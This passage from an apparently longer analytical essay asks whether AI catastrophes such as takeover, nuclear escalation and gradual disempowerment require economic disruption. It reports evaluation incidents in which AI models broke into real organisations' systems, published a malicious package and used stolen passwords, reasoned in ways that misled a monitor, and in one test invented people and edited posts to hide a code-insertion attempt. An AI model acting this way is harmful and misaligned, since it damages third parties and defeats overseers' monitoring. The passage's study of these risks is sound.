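An AI takeover would still differ from an ordinary industrial accident, because the AI would be planning against people. Radioactive material from a damaged reactor doesn't respond to the people cleaning it up, but an AI seeking power could, perhaps by hiding copies of itself or by behaving well until its operators stopped watching. So a takeover would involve an intention to take control, even if no human shared it and the AI felt no malice.

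None of the six premises mentions job losses or an economic boom, and Carlsmith says the economy need not grow at any particular rate before people lose power. Economic change could make a takeover easier, though, because an AI system could control an automated factory more readily than one that needs human workers. Carlsmith also describes a version in which many AI systems together take power from people while driving most of the world's economic growth. That would disrupt the economy, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

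### Useful but not pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals and denies that this shows much about what AI will do. The argument moves between three claims:

- power would help many agents achieve their goals
- many agents will therefore pursue power
- many will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control

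Carlsmith's conclusion depends on something like the last claim, but most of the arguments support only the first. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system with several values might hold back for similar reasons.

Misalignment also comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. Anyone who claims that misalignment will be catastrophic has to show that AI will care so little about human control, or so much about something else, that it would accept disempowering everyone.

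Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power is useful for most goals. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), concerns agents that keep their options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad argues that it doesn't establish the catastrophic claim either. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea but thinks it may not predict much, because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If Tarsney is right, the behaviour of today's much weaker systems is a poor guide to whether the argument holds for the systems it is mainly about.

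Thorstad also doubts that capable AI would misunderstand its goals so badly. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. The standard examples of AI pursuing the wrong goal involve much simpler systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests.

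GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that language models understand what people want. It is weaker evidence of how they would behave in the middle of a difficult task, but we now have some direct evidence of that.

### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic published a much fuller assessment, which added a fourth incident, from January.

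All four happened in hacking exercises, where the model had to find hidden text on a target computer. The instructions described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the real internet accessible. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which tried to solve its exercise by publishing a malicious program on PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, so it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number, and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It eventually published the program, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies checking new software for threats. One of these companies leaked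 its passwords, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the systems it was dealing with were real. It once noted that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups seemed "like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that attacking the real PyPI would be wrong, and then decided that it was probably in a simulation. When security companies installed its program, it took the companies for actors in the exercise. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.

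Anthropic then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's output stated its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the harmful step stayed at about 45%. Only an outright statement that the system was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the program by its original route.

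The other three models made different mistakes:

- Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it had found a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had almost the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target, concluded that the whole internet was a replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but in replays from that point it stopped only 5.5% of the time.
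- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for ending the task didn't work. After that it broke into an outside organisation's computer, and it tried to give up seven more times over the course of the run.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, meaning that they kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm. It also concluded that they had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards carrying on. It found no sign that they were pursuing any goal beyond finishing the exercise, and no attempt to conceal what they had done.

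That last finding is about the models' actions, and Anthropic is less sure that their stated beliefs were genuine. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic told it the answer was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal activity also found weak signs of doubts it hadn't expressed. In July the company had accepted the models' claims that they believed they were in a simulation, and it now says it should not have made such strong claims.

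A model's misleading reasoning can defeat safeguards whether or not the model intends to mislead. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, in which the model's reasoning repeatedly claimed that nothing was real. These claims misled the monitor, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw worse behavior in its own tests that July. In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code. Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases, but the same model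 did try to conceal its actions in AISI's tests.

### What a handful of incidents can show

These incidents show that AI can attack real organisations when neither its developer nor its user wants it to. They also give a small example of the reasoning Carlsmith describes. Mythos 5 pursued email accounts, money and other people's passwords because they would help it finish an exercise. There is now evidence, as well as philosophical argument, that AI can seek resources nobody told it to seek.

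The incidents offer much less support for the rest of Carlsmith's argument. None of the models in Anthropic's four cases resisted being shut down, and one repeatedly tried to quit. Their aims stayed narrow, and the resources they sought were tiny compared with control over humanity. Thorstad could reasonably say that these models pursued something useful without pursuing it to a catastrophic degree.

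But they do weaken the evidence from asking GPT-4o what it would do, because a model can give the right answer about a hypothetical situation and fail to recognize when it is in that situation. Anthropic asked its research model 300 times whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no 225 times, but in 210 of those answers it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do.

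Nobody can calculate from these cases how often such behaviour would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs, all in tests built by the same outside company, with the usual safeguards switched off. AISI's agents behaved this way in 10 of 122 runs, including 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about one in five). But AISI had deliberately left the internet open, and some of the tasks wrongly appeared to have no legitimate solution. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

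Mythos 5 may also be unusually prone to harmful behaviour. In a simulated version of the exercise, it did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while two newer models did so in just over 30%. An automated tester was trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and the models correctly thought they were in a simulation, so these percentages don't measure how they would behave in a real office.

The break-ins required a capable model, a difficult task and an internet connection that somebody had failed to close. They didn't depend on any change in employment, wages or growth.

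### A war that neither side wants

In the break-ins, AI did something its developers hadn't intended. AI could also contribute to a catastrophe while working exactly as designed. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) pointed out that discussions of AI tended to sort risks into misuse, where somebody uses it badly, and accidents, where the system misbehaves. This directs attention to the last person or machine in the chain of events that leads to harm. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the incentives and pressures that make a harmful choice likely whoever is making it. If those pressures are strong enough, stopping one person or machine won't prevent the harm.

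Technology can contribute to a catastrophe even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. The railways of 1914 may be an example. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, European armies relied on interlocking train timetables that forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A government that waited risked being too late, so the railways may have helped turn a crisis into a world war.

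AI could put similar pressure on governments with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, which is why countries hide missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. If AI could find these missiles by combining data from satellites and other sensors, a government might fear losing its weapons before it could use them.

Suppose a leader prefers peace to any war, and would suffer a loss of 100 if the enemy struck first. By striking first, the leader would lose 60, because enough enemy missiles would survive to retaliate. Striking first then makes sense only if the leader thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60%. If AI finds most of the enemy's hidden missiles, the loss from striking first might be only 20, and the threshold drops to 20%. The enemy's leader can do the same calculation. Each now has more reason to fear the other,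 though both still prefer peace.

A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on the way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A government that feared losing its weapons within minutes might want software to assess such warnings and recommend a response, and its rival would then feel pressure to be equally fast. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, thought America would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed".

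Finally, something ambiguous happens, such as a radar fault or an exercise that looks like preparation for an attack. Even if the software gives a sensible estimate of the danger and the leader makes a sensible decision based on it, that decision could start a nuclear war, because there is less time to check and the threshold for striking is lower.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes simulated crises in which a language model ran each of eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The countries tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

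Payne (2026) tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*, where GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. They sometimes reduced the violence but never gave way. GPT-5.2 escalated fairly little in open-ended games and much more in games with a stated deadline.

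A deadline in a game differs from having ten minutes to decide whether a warning is real. No lives were at stake, and the models may have treated the games as fiction. People can be aggressive in war games too, so comparing models with humans is more useful than testing models alone. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave an imagined crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their choices.

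These results are a good reason not to let today's models make decisions about war. No government has said it plans to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over that decision. The results are less relevant to the structural danger, which doesn't depend on aggressive AI. A perfectly accurate system for finding submarines could create that danger, and so could a cautious AI adviser that was faster than its human critics.

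AI could also make war less likely, by recognising false alarms or giving leaders earlier and clearer warning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible the nuclear scenario was, and that is still unknown. But *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* seems right that the scenario requires neither malice nor incompetence. It doesn't require economic disruption either, because armies could adopt these systems while unemployment and growth stayed normal, and the economic collapse would come after the war had started.

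### Who is to blame for an "accident"?

Structural pressure can also explain failures that at first look like simple accidents. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They worried that an oversensitive car would look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

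The AI researcher David Krueger thinks "accident" is the wrong word for such cases. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argues that it makes a disaster sound unpredictable when it was a "painfully obviously risk that was not taken seriously enough". In his view, developers who ignored the danger should have known better, and their good intentions would be no excuse. He also worries that the word hides the incentives that push developers to be careless.

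Several researchers replied that people often blame someone for an accident. Rohin Shah said that everyone calls the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, yet many people blame Boeing for them. He thought calling a risk "structural" was more likely to excuse people, since it suggests that no particular person or company is at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but feared that talking about accidents would lead people to think developers only needed to be more careful.

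Steven Byrnes defended the distinction because many people, when he tells them that AI might kill everyone, assume he means that somebody will use it to do so, and they go on assuming it however often he corrects them. He argued that some word has to separate a disaster that the developers wanted from one that they didn't. Rob Bensinger thought the main problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate. He also doubted that "recklessness" would be better, because researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning wasn't about them.

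Much of this is a disagreement about a word, and the law already has better ones. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five levels of responsibility, to which one can attach examples from AI:

| Level | What the person knew | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | A terrorist uses AI to make a weapon |
| Oblique intent | Knew that harm would follow, but was after something else | A company keeps using an AI system that it knows is poisoning a river |
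| Recklessness | Knew that there was a real chance of harm | A developer releases a model that it thinks has a 5% chance of escaping control |
| Negligence | Should have known | A laboratory never checks whether its test computers can reach the internet |
| Accident | Could not reasonably have known | A model fails in a way that no sensible test would have revealed |

Krueger's objection is strongest for the three middle levels, which the choice between misuse and accident leaves out. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023) classifies large-scale risks from AI by who is responsible for them. One of its categories, wilful indifference, covers some of these middle cases. It applies when creators seeking profit or influence knowingly allow their AI system to do widespread harm. *TASRA* lists it separately from harm by criminals or states, from systems whose effects are larger or worse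 than their creators expected, and from cases in which so many people contribute that nobody is mainly responsible.

In practice it can be hard to tell which level applies. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with training meant to teach the model to accept failure when it couldn't finish a task legitimately. The company was unsure how good this training was and had weak evidence that it made the model lazy. The version without it scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within normal variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version, which later attacked PyPI. The company now thinks removing the training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's bad behaviour.

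Anthropic had tested for problems and the difference looked small, so this wasn't wilful indifference. But the company did have a weak warning, and it chose the more usable product in a market where customers could easily go elsewhere. Future developers may have less excuse, because after Christiano's public forecast nobody in the industry could plausibly call an AI takeover unforeseeable. Some might still argue that leaving AI development to less careful companies would be worse, a claim about incentives that may or may not be true.

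### When malice is necessary

A terrorist attack needs a malicious person by definition, and a coup needs someone who wants power, though that person might sincerely expect to rule well. No human has to be malicious for a misaligned AI to take control, for people to gradually hand over control of society, or for two frightened governments to start a war. A war can also end in catastrophe without anyone intending it.

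However, malice makes the other routes more likely. Someone could deliberately train an AI system to seek power, or fake a missile warning during a crisis. Unlike a configuration mistake, a malicious person also looks for the weakest safeguard and tries again after failing.

How much intent matters depends on how many people could cause a disaster by mistake. As an invented example, suppose ten companies each have an independent 1% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous system, so the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If malicious people add a separate 3% risk, the total is 12.3%, and stopping all of them would reduce it by only about a fifth. If attacks were much more likely than mistakes, stopping malicious people would remove most of the risk.

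Some protections work against both. Anthropic found that the filters it uses to stop customers from hacking with Claude would also have blocked its three main incidents, which involved no customer. The filters were off during those incidents because security tests normally run without them.

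## Can economic change itself amount to a catastrophe?

An engineered pandemic, an AI takeover or a nuclear war would be a catastrophe whatever had happened to the economy first. Some researchers think economic change could itself be a catastrophe. They worry that once nobody needs people's work, people might slowly lose their say over how the world is run and never get it back. If they are right, at least one kind of existential catastrophe requires economic change, because the change is part of it.

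### Hardship and lost influence

At a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Altman had called superhuman intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman had been writing about extinction, and people on Twitter mocked Blumenthal's remark.

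Poverty and powerlessness can occur separately:

| | People can still change course | People have permanently lost that power |
|---|---|---|
| Most people live well | Ordinary prosperity | Existential catastrophe without hardship |
| Most people are poor | Severe hardship, as in the Great Depression | Existential catastrophe with hardship |

The Great Depression was terrible, but people kept the power to respond to it. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933. Voters had replaced the government the year before, and the new one introduced unemployment insurance and public pensions.

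Economic change can also kill on a catastrophic scale without being existential. Around three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the harvest had not been exceptionally bad, and that many labourers starved because wartime inflation pushed up the price of rice much faster than their wages. Other scholars put more weight on a shortage of food. If Sen was right, people can starve during an economic boom because they have nothing to sell that would pay for food. Modern welfare states protect people much better against this, as long as they keep paying benefits.

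### Why institutions look after people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. Employers need workers, broadcasters and film studios need people's attention, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and enough public consent to rule without constant force. People can also influence institutions directly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, but this dependence gives institutions a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content even when nobody is voting.

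Countries that depend on oil revenue are the usual evidence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that their governments have little incentive to look after citizens whose work they don't tax. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both are fairly rich countries with extensive public services. It is more relevant that their citizens can't vote their rulers out. Norway also has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before it found any, though it also still needs its people to work.

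Doing necessary work doesn't guarantee influence either. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar and have almost no political rights, while citizens receive generous benefits. Work gives people bargaining power mainly when they are free to stop. So there is good evidence that being needed helps people keep their influence, but it is much less certain that they would lose it if they were no longer needed.

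The next claim is that AI could end the need for people. Machines have replaced workers for centuries, and the workers or their children have mostly found other work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that new kinds of work in America appeared roughly as fast as machines took over old ones between 1947 and 1987, and about half as fast over the next 30 years. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to break this pattern, because AI that could do most mental work could do the new jobs too. People may still invent kinds of work that nobody can imagine today, but they would earn a living from it only if they did it better or more cheaply than AI, or if customers insisted on a human.

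People can lose influence without anyone intending it. Competition can push companies to replace their staff with AI, and a ministry might let AI draft its regulations because the drafts are better and arrive sooner. These pressures apply even if AI improves only a little each year.

### How the losses could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together, and that each loss would make the others worse. Suppose the most profitable companies mainly sell computing power to other companies' AI systems. They could lobby for laws that give data centres priority over households when electricity is short, and fund media that present this as progress. Voters who accept that view would elect politicians who allow more automation, leaving the companies richer and workers with less bargaining power when the cycle repeats.

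The least familiar part of the argument concerns culture. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them have tended to die out, partly because a society of sick or starving people can't produce much or defend itself. If machines did this work, a society's culture could become very bad for its people while the society stayed rich and powerful. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which is mostly critical of the theory, accepts this point but argues that people would still choose what to watch and read, and that they have strong instincts against ideologies that would kill them.

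Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible. By the time most people wanted to reverse it, they might have no work to withhold and no officials who understood how to run the government without AI. In the worst case, the economy would stop maintaining the farms and supply chains that keep people alive, because other buyers would pay more for the land and energy.

This is the least supported claim in the argument. Excluded groups, including people with no vote and very little money, have often gained power, but often when others needed them. Several European countries extended the vote around the end of the First World War, after ordinary men had served in the armies and women had worked in the factories. History therefore gives some reason to expect recovery, but much of that evidence comes from times when people's work or military service was needed, and AI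 might remove that need.

### A government that taxes wages

In a September 2026 working paper for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues model the American economy up to 2030 under three scenarios with different assumptions about AI. In the most extreme scenario, AI affects about half of the tasks that cognitive workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) did in 2025, and creates no new tasks for people.

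| In 2030 | Without AI | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth per year | 2.0% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Total pay, compared with no AI | – | 1.4% higher | 0.5% higher |
| Income from capital, compared with no AI | – | 19% higher | 81% higher |

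In the extreme scenario, the economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, but workers as a group earn almost exactly the same. Owners of capital receive nearly all the gain. Builders, electricians and others whose work AI doesn't affect earn about a third more per person because they have become relatively scarce. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower.

If output without AI is 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to capital, a government that taxes wages at 30% and nothing else collects 18. In the extreme scenario, output is 132 but wages are still about 60, so the government still collects about 18, and its revenue falls from 18% of output to under 14%. Meanwhile, about three times as many people are unemployed, and the government has to pay a third more to hire a builder.

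Korinek and colleagues calculate that payments worth about 9% of output, or about 12 in this example, would restore cognitive workers' income to what it would have been without AI. To raise this from wages, the government would have to increase its tax rate from 30% to 50%. It could instead take about a sixth of the income from capital, which has risen from 40 to a little over 72. The owners would still have about 50% more than they would have had without AI. A real government would find this harder because owners can move their money abroad or lobby against the tax, but the economy would produce enough to compensate the workers.

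This solution creates a political danger because a government that taxes capital depends less on workers. The government in the example now raises two-fifths of its revenue from capital. Suppose that much later the economy has grown to 1,000, the labour share has fallen to 5%, and tax rates are the same. Total wages are 50, not much less than before, but they provide less than a tenth of government revenue, so losing all the taxes workers pay would barely affect the budget. The token-tax paper therefore recommends that governments start taxing AI early, while they still have a reason to care what happens to workers.

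Korinek and colleagues don't predict any of this, and they attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Their model leaves out politics, financial crises and catastrophic risks, and it assumes no rapid progress in robotics. Even in the extreme scenario, workers receive 45% of national income in 2030, and a general strike would still be devastating. The scenario describes a severe disruption of employment, wages and growth, and at most an early stage of gradual disempowerment.

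### Could it happen in comfort?

An existential catastrophe of this kind could begin without an economic crisis. In the substantial scenario, unemployment is below 5% in 2030, the average wage is slightly higher than it would have been without AI, and the economy is growing a little faster than it did at the height of the dot-com boom. But the labour share has fallen four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. If it kept falling one point a year, it would reach 10% around 2076. The change would be enormous but slow. Growing public payments could make up for the lost wages, and many people might welcome the free time.

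Unemployment could stay low even during a fast transition. Korinek and colleagues also ran the extreme scenario assuming that pay in cognitive jobs adjusts immediately. Pay in those jobs ended up 42% lower than it would have been without AI, but overall unemployment was only 3.1%, below its normal level, because the lower pay led employers to keep their staff.

People could also lose influence without losing jobs or pay. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will compete with people who use AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. For example, newspaper editors who let an assistant choose their stories might publish more than their rivals and win readers, but the assistant might favour stories the editors wouldn't think important. If this happened across many professions, decisions could drift away from what people value while everyone still had a job.

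Gradual disempowerment in its full form still seems to require a large economic transformation. If workers earned 60% of national income, employers and governments would depend on them. Even if AI made many of the decisions, institutions would still have their main reason to look after people, and people would be in a strong position to take decisions back. But gradual disempowerment doesn't require economic disruption in the sense of rapid change, and it could happen without a recession, a financial crash or high unemployment.

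### Money without power

Jess Whittlestone, who works on AI policy, thinks Blumenthal's remark was less foolish than it sounded. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, she argues that if AI did almost all work, people could become so irrelevant that they had little control over the resources they need to survive. Job loss might then be the first stage of losing everything.

She says this assumes, among other things, that AI becomes better than people at most mental tasks, that employers automate a large majority of valuable work, and that people lose high-level control over the AI systems in the economy. She considers these assumptions debatable but not unreasonable. The last one matters most, because if people keep that control, they can still solve mass unemployment. Her argument gives a reason to take job displacement seriously as a possible route to disempowerment, but it doesn't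 show that losing jobs usually leads there.

Different policies look useful if the concern is that people will lose power, not just income. Governments often consider a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as the answer to mass unemployment. Whittlestone points out that it gives people money but not power. A worker can threaten to leave, but someone living on a government payment has no similar leverage over the government. She suggests considering whether people should keep certain jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure, even if AI could do them better. This would protect too few workers to do much about unemployment, but it might preserve some human control.

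The payment itself could be more secure than this suggests. American pensioners don't work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their benefits because pensioners vote in large numbers. This is strong evidence that people can have political influence without working. But pensioners are a minority living among workers who expect to retire one day, and no country has tried to run a democracy in which almost nobody works.

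### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe how each change makes the next one worse, but not how people might notice, organise and push back. He thinks such resistance makes a smooth slide into powerlessness unlikely. He makes a similar objection to a scenario in which several smaller harms combine into collapse.

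Jedlička gives historical examples of workers resisting new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Many of the workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost work or freedom to it. The struggle could redirect or even halt AI development before AI could replace most people. He calls such a break a "social singularity" because the expectation of powerful AI would cause it.

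He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies much more tightly. If one large region kept people in charge, humanity as a whole would not be disempowered.

These are good reasons to doubt that the process would be smooth, but weaker reasons to doubt where it could end. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. The Hollywood writers succeeded because studios needed scripts and had no good substitute for the writers. If AI could write the scripts, a strike would save the studios money and put little pressure on them to negotiate. So resistance is most likely to work early, before most people have felt much harm.

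People who resisted late would have to rely on votes, sabotage or force. Kulveit and colleagues suppose that a government with AI-powered security forces could prevent a revolution. Jedlička thinks they dismiss the possibility of conflict too quickly, but he accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order and that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

Differences between countries would help only if the more cautious ones could survive the competition. A country that insisted on human judges and managers might grow more slowly, but it could still be rich. It would be in much more danger if it also insisted on human generals while its rivals' armies were much faster. Nuclear weapons might still protect it, because a country doesn't have to match its enemies' speed to deter them.

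### Owners, voters and the law

Even if people stopped earning wages, some would still own companies, land and machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers this the main flaw in the economic argument. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between huge numbers of copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them. And if AI systems somehow became rich, governments could tax them. The essay concludes that a few people might end up with nearly all the power, but sees little reason to expect everyone to lose it.

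This is a strong reply to the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered, but it is much less reassuring for most people. The poorer half of American households own only about 1% of the country's shares, so they couldn't live on dividends. Whether rule by a few thousand owners would count as an existential catastrophe depends partly on whose influence matters, which Sienicki and Sienicki say is a question of values. It would be odd to say that humanity had kept its influence if nearly everyone except some billionaires had permanently lost theirs.

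Owners might lose control too. Most shareholders already have little idea what their companies do from day to day, and rely on managers to act for them. If AI replaced the managers, owners could remain rich on paper while AI made every important decision. But relying on managers has worked reasonably well for owners so far. Managers sometimes waste shareholders' money, yet shareholders still receive large profits and can sell their shares or replace the board. The theory can explain why this would stop working only if it assumes that AI systems won't faithfully serve their owners.

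*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to construct such a case. It imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival regions. Their AI systems don't seek power but are partly misaligned, and the people who deploy them most freely get ahead. People come to accept AI spending resources on its own projects, even worthless ones, and prefer assistants that flatter them to ones that warn them. Sensible investors keep their share for a while but become a shrinking minority. The essay describes this scenario as more convincing than expected, but guesses that everyone losing power after the technical problem of alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

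*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Even after automation, a majority of voters would still have the legal right to tax the owners of AI heavily, ban AI from certain offices or break up the companies.

But formal authority can outlast real power. Japan's emperors kept their throne for centuries while military rulers governed in their name. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) describes a future in which people still vote and parliaments still approve budgets, but AI systems have already determined the options. Sahoo's simulations suggest that people could pass the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with ordinary safeguards. These estimates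 depend on the model's assumptions, so they are not evidence about how long the real process would take.

The Japanese example also supports the other side. Rebels overthrew the last of these military rulers in the emperor's name in 1868, and his old title helped make the new government legitimate. Voting rights that had become mostly ceremonial could similarly give people a way to reclaim power, as long as the army and police still obeyed an elected government.

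A slow process should also be easier to correct than a sudden one, because people can see what is going wrong. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it may therefore be better to deal with this problem later, when people understand it better and have more capable AI to help. Governments have a mixed record of correcting slow problems. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the phase-out worked. They have known about climate change for just as long and have done far less about it, partly because fossil fuels were worth much more to them than those chemicals. AI would probably be more like fossil fuels in this respect. Waiting could also make correction harder, because the people who would have to demand it may have less bargaining power each year.

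### An AI adviser for everyone

If everyone had a loyal, honest AI system, it could warn them when a policy would hurt them, manage their savings and argue their case to officials. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies the same point to the powerful, and questions how the presidents of America and China and the heads of the leading AI companies could lose power by accident if honest and extremely capable advisers were telling them what was happening. These leaders are also few enough that they might be able to agree to stop.

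Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, accepts that such advisers would help a little, but points out that companies and governments would have them too. Today, someone who sues a large company faces a better legal team, but the company still relies on human thinking, and one clever lawyer can sometimes beat it. If computers do the thinking, the company can buy more of it. Its AI systems could also work together towards one goal, while millions of personal advisers would serve people who want different things.

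Kulveit thinks people would lose an advantage they now have over companies. A company is often clumsier than an individual because its members misunderstand each other and have their own ambitions, and AI could remove that weakness. He therefore thinks people would also need something like a state whose purpose is to keep its citizens powerful. Such a state could give everyone a capable adviser, much as courts provide lawyers for defendants who can't afford one, and limit what companies may use against citizens. But it would have to keep doing this after it had stopped depending on its citizens, which is the original problem.

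Kulveit's second doubt is about where people's wishes come from. If the surrounding culture has persuaded people to want something harmful, an adviser that faithfully gives them what they want does not protect them, and one that overruled them for their own good would no longer be simply loyal.

Whether personal advisers would be enough depends largely on whether groups cooperate more or less easily when all their members become more intelligent. Better advisers could help millions of people with similar interests find each other and agree on a plan, which ordinary citizens have always found difficult. But they could also help each side in a dispute invent cleverer threats. Kulveit's research group began testing how AI systems of different abilities bargain with each other, but by June 2025 it had scaled the work back to almost nothing for lack of money.

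The case for advisers also depends on developers being able to make AI loyal. If they can't, the danger may look more like the takeovers that Carlsmith describes. If they succeed completely, most of the reasons owners and leaders might lose control disappear. Gradual disempowerment of everyone is most plausible when AI is good enough to use widely but not entirely loyal. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this state probably wouldn't last, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on improving alignment. This work might succeed within a few years, unless the systems were bad at it or secretly sabotaged it.

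Even a complete success would not settle how much people should delegate. The essay argues that refusing to let AI make important decisions could be a serious mistake if the AI is wiser and less selfish than any politician. A patient who lets a surgeon operate hasn't been disempowered, because the patient chose the surgeon and can choose another next time. By the same standard, people could leave nearly every decision to AI without a catastrophe, as long as they could still take the decisions back.

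## Does economic disruption make other catastrophes more likely?

Economic disruption could contribute to catastrophes that don't require it. A country with mass unemployment might respond badly to a released pathogen or an AI system that had escaped from its developer, even though unemployment doesn't cause either. Disruption could also make such catastrophes less likely, by frightening people into controlling AI before something worse happens.

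### Many small harms and one shock

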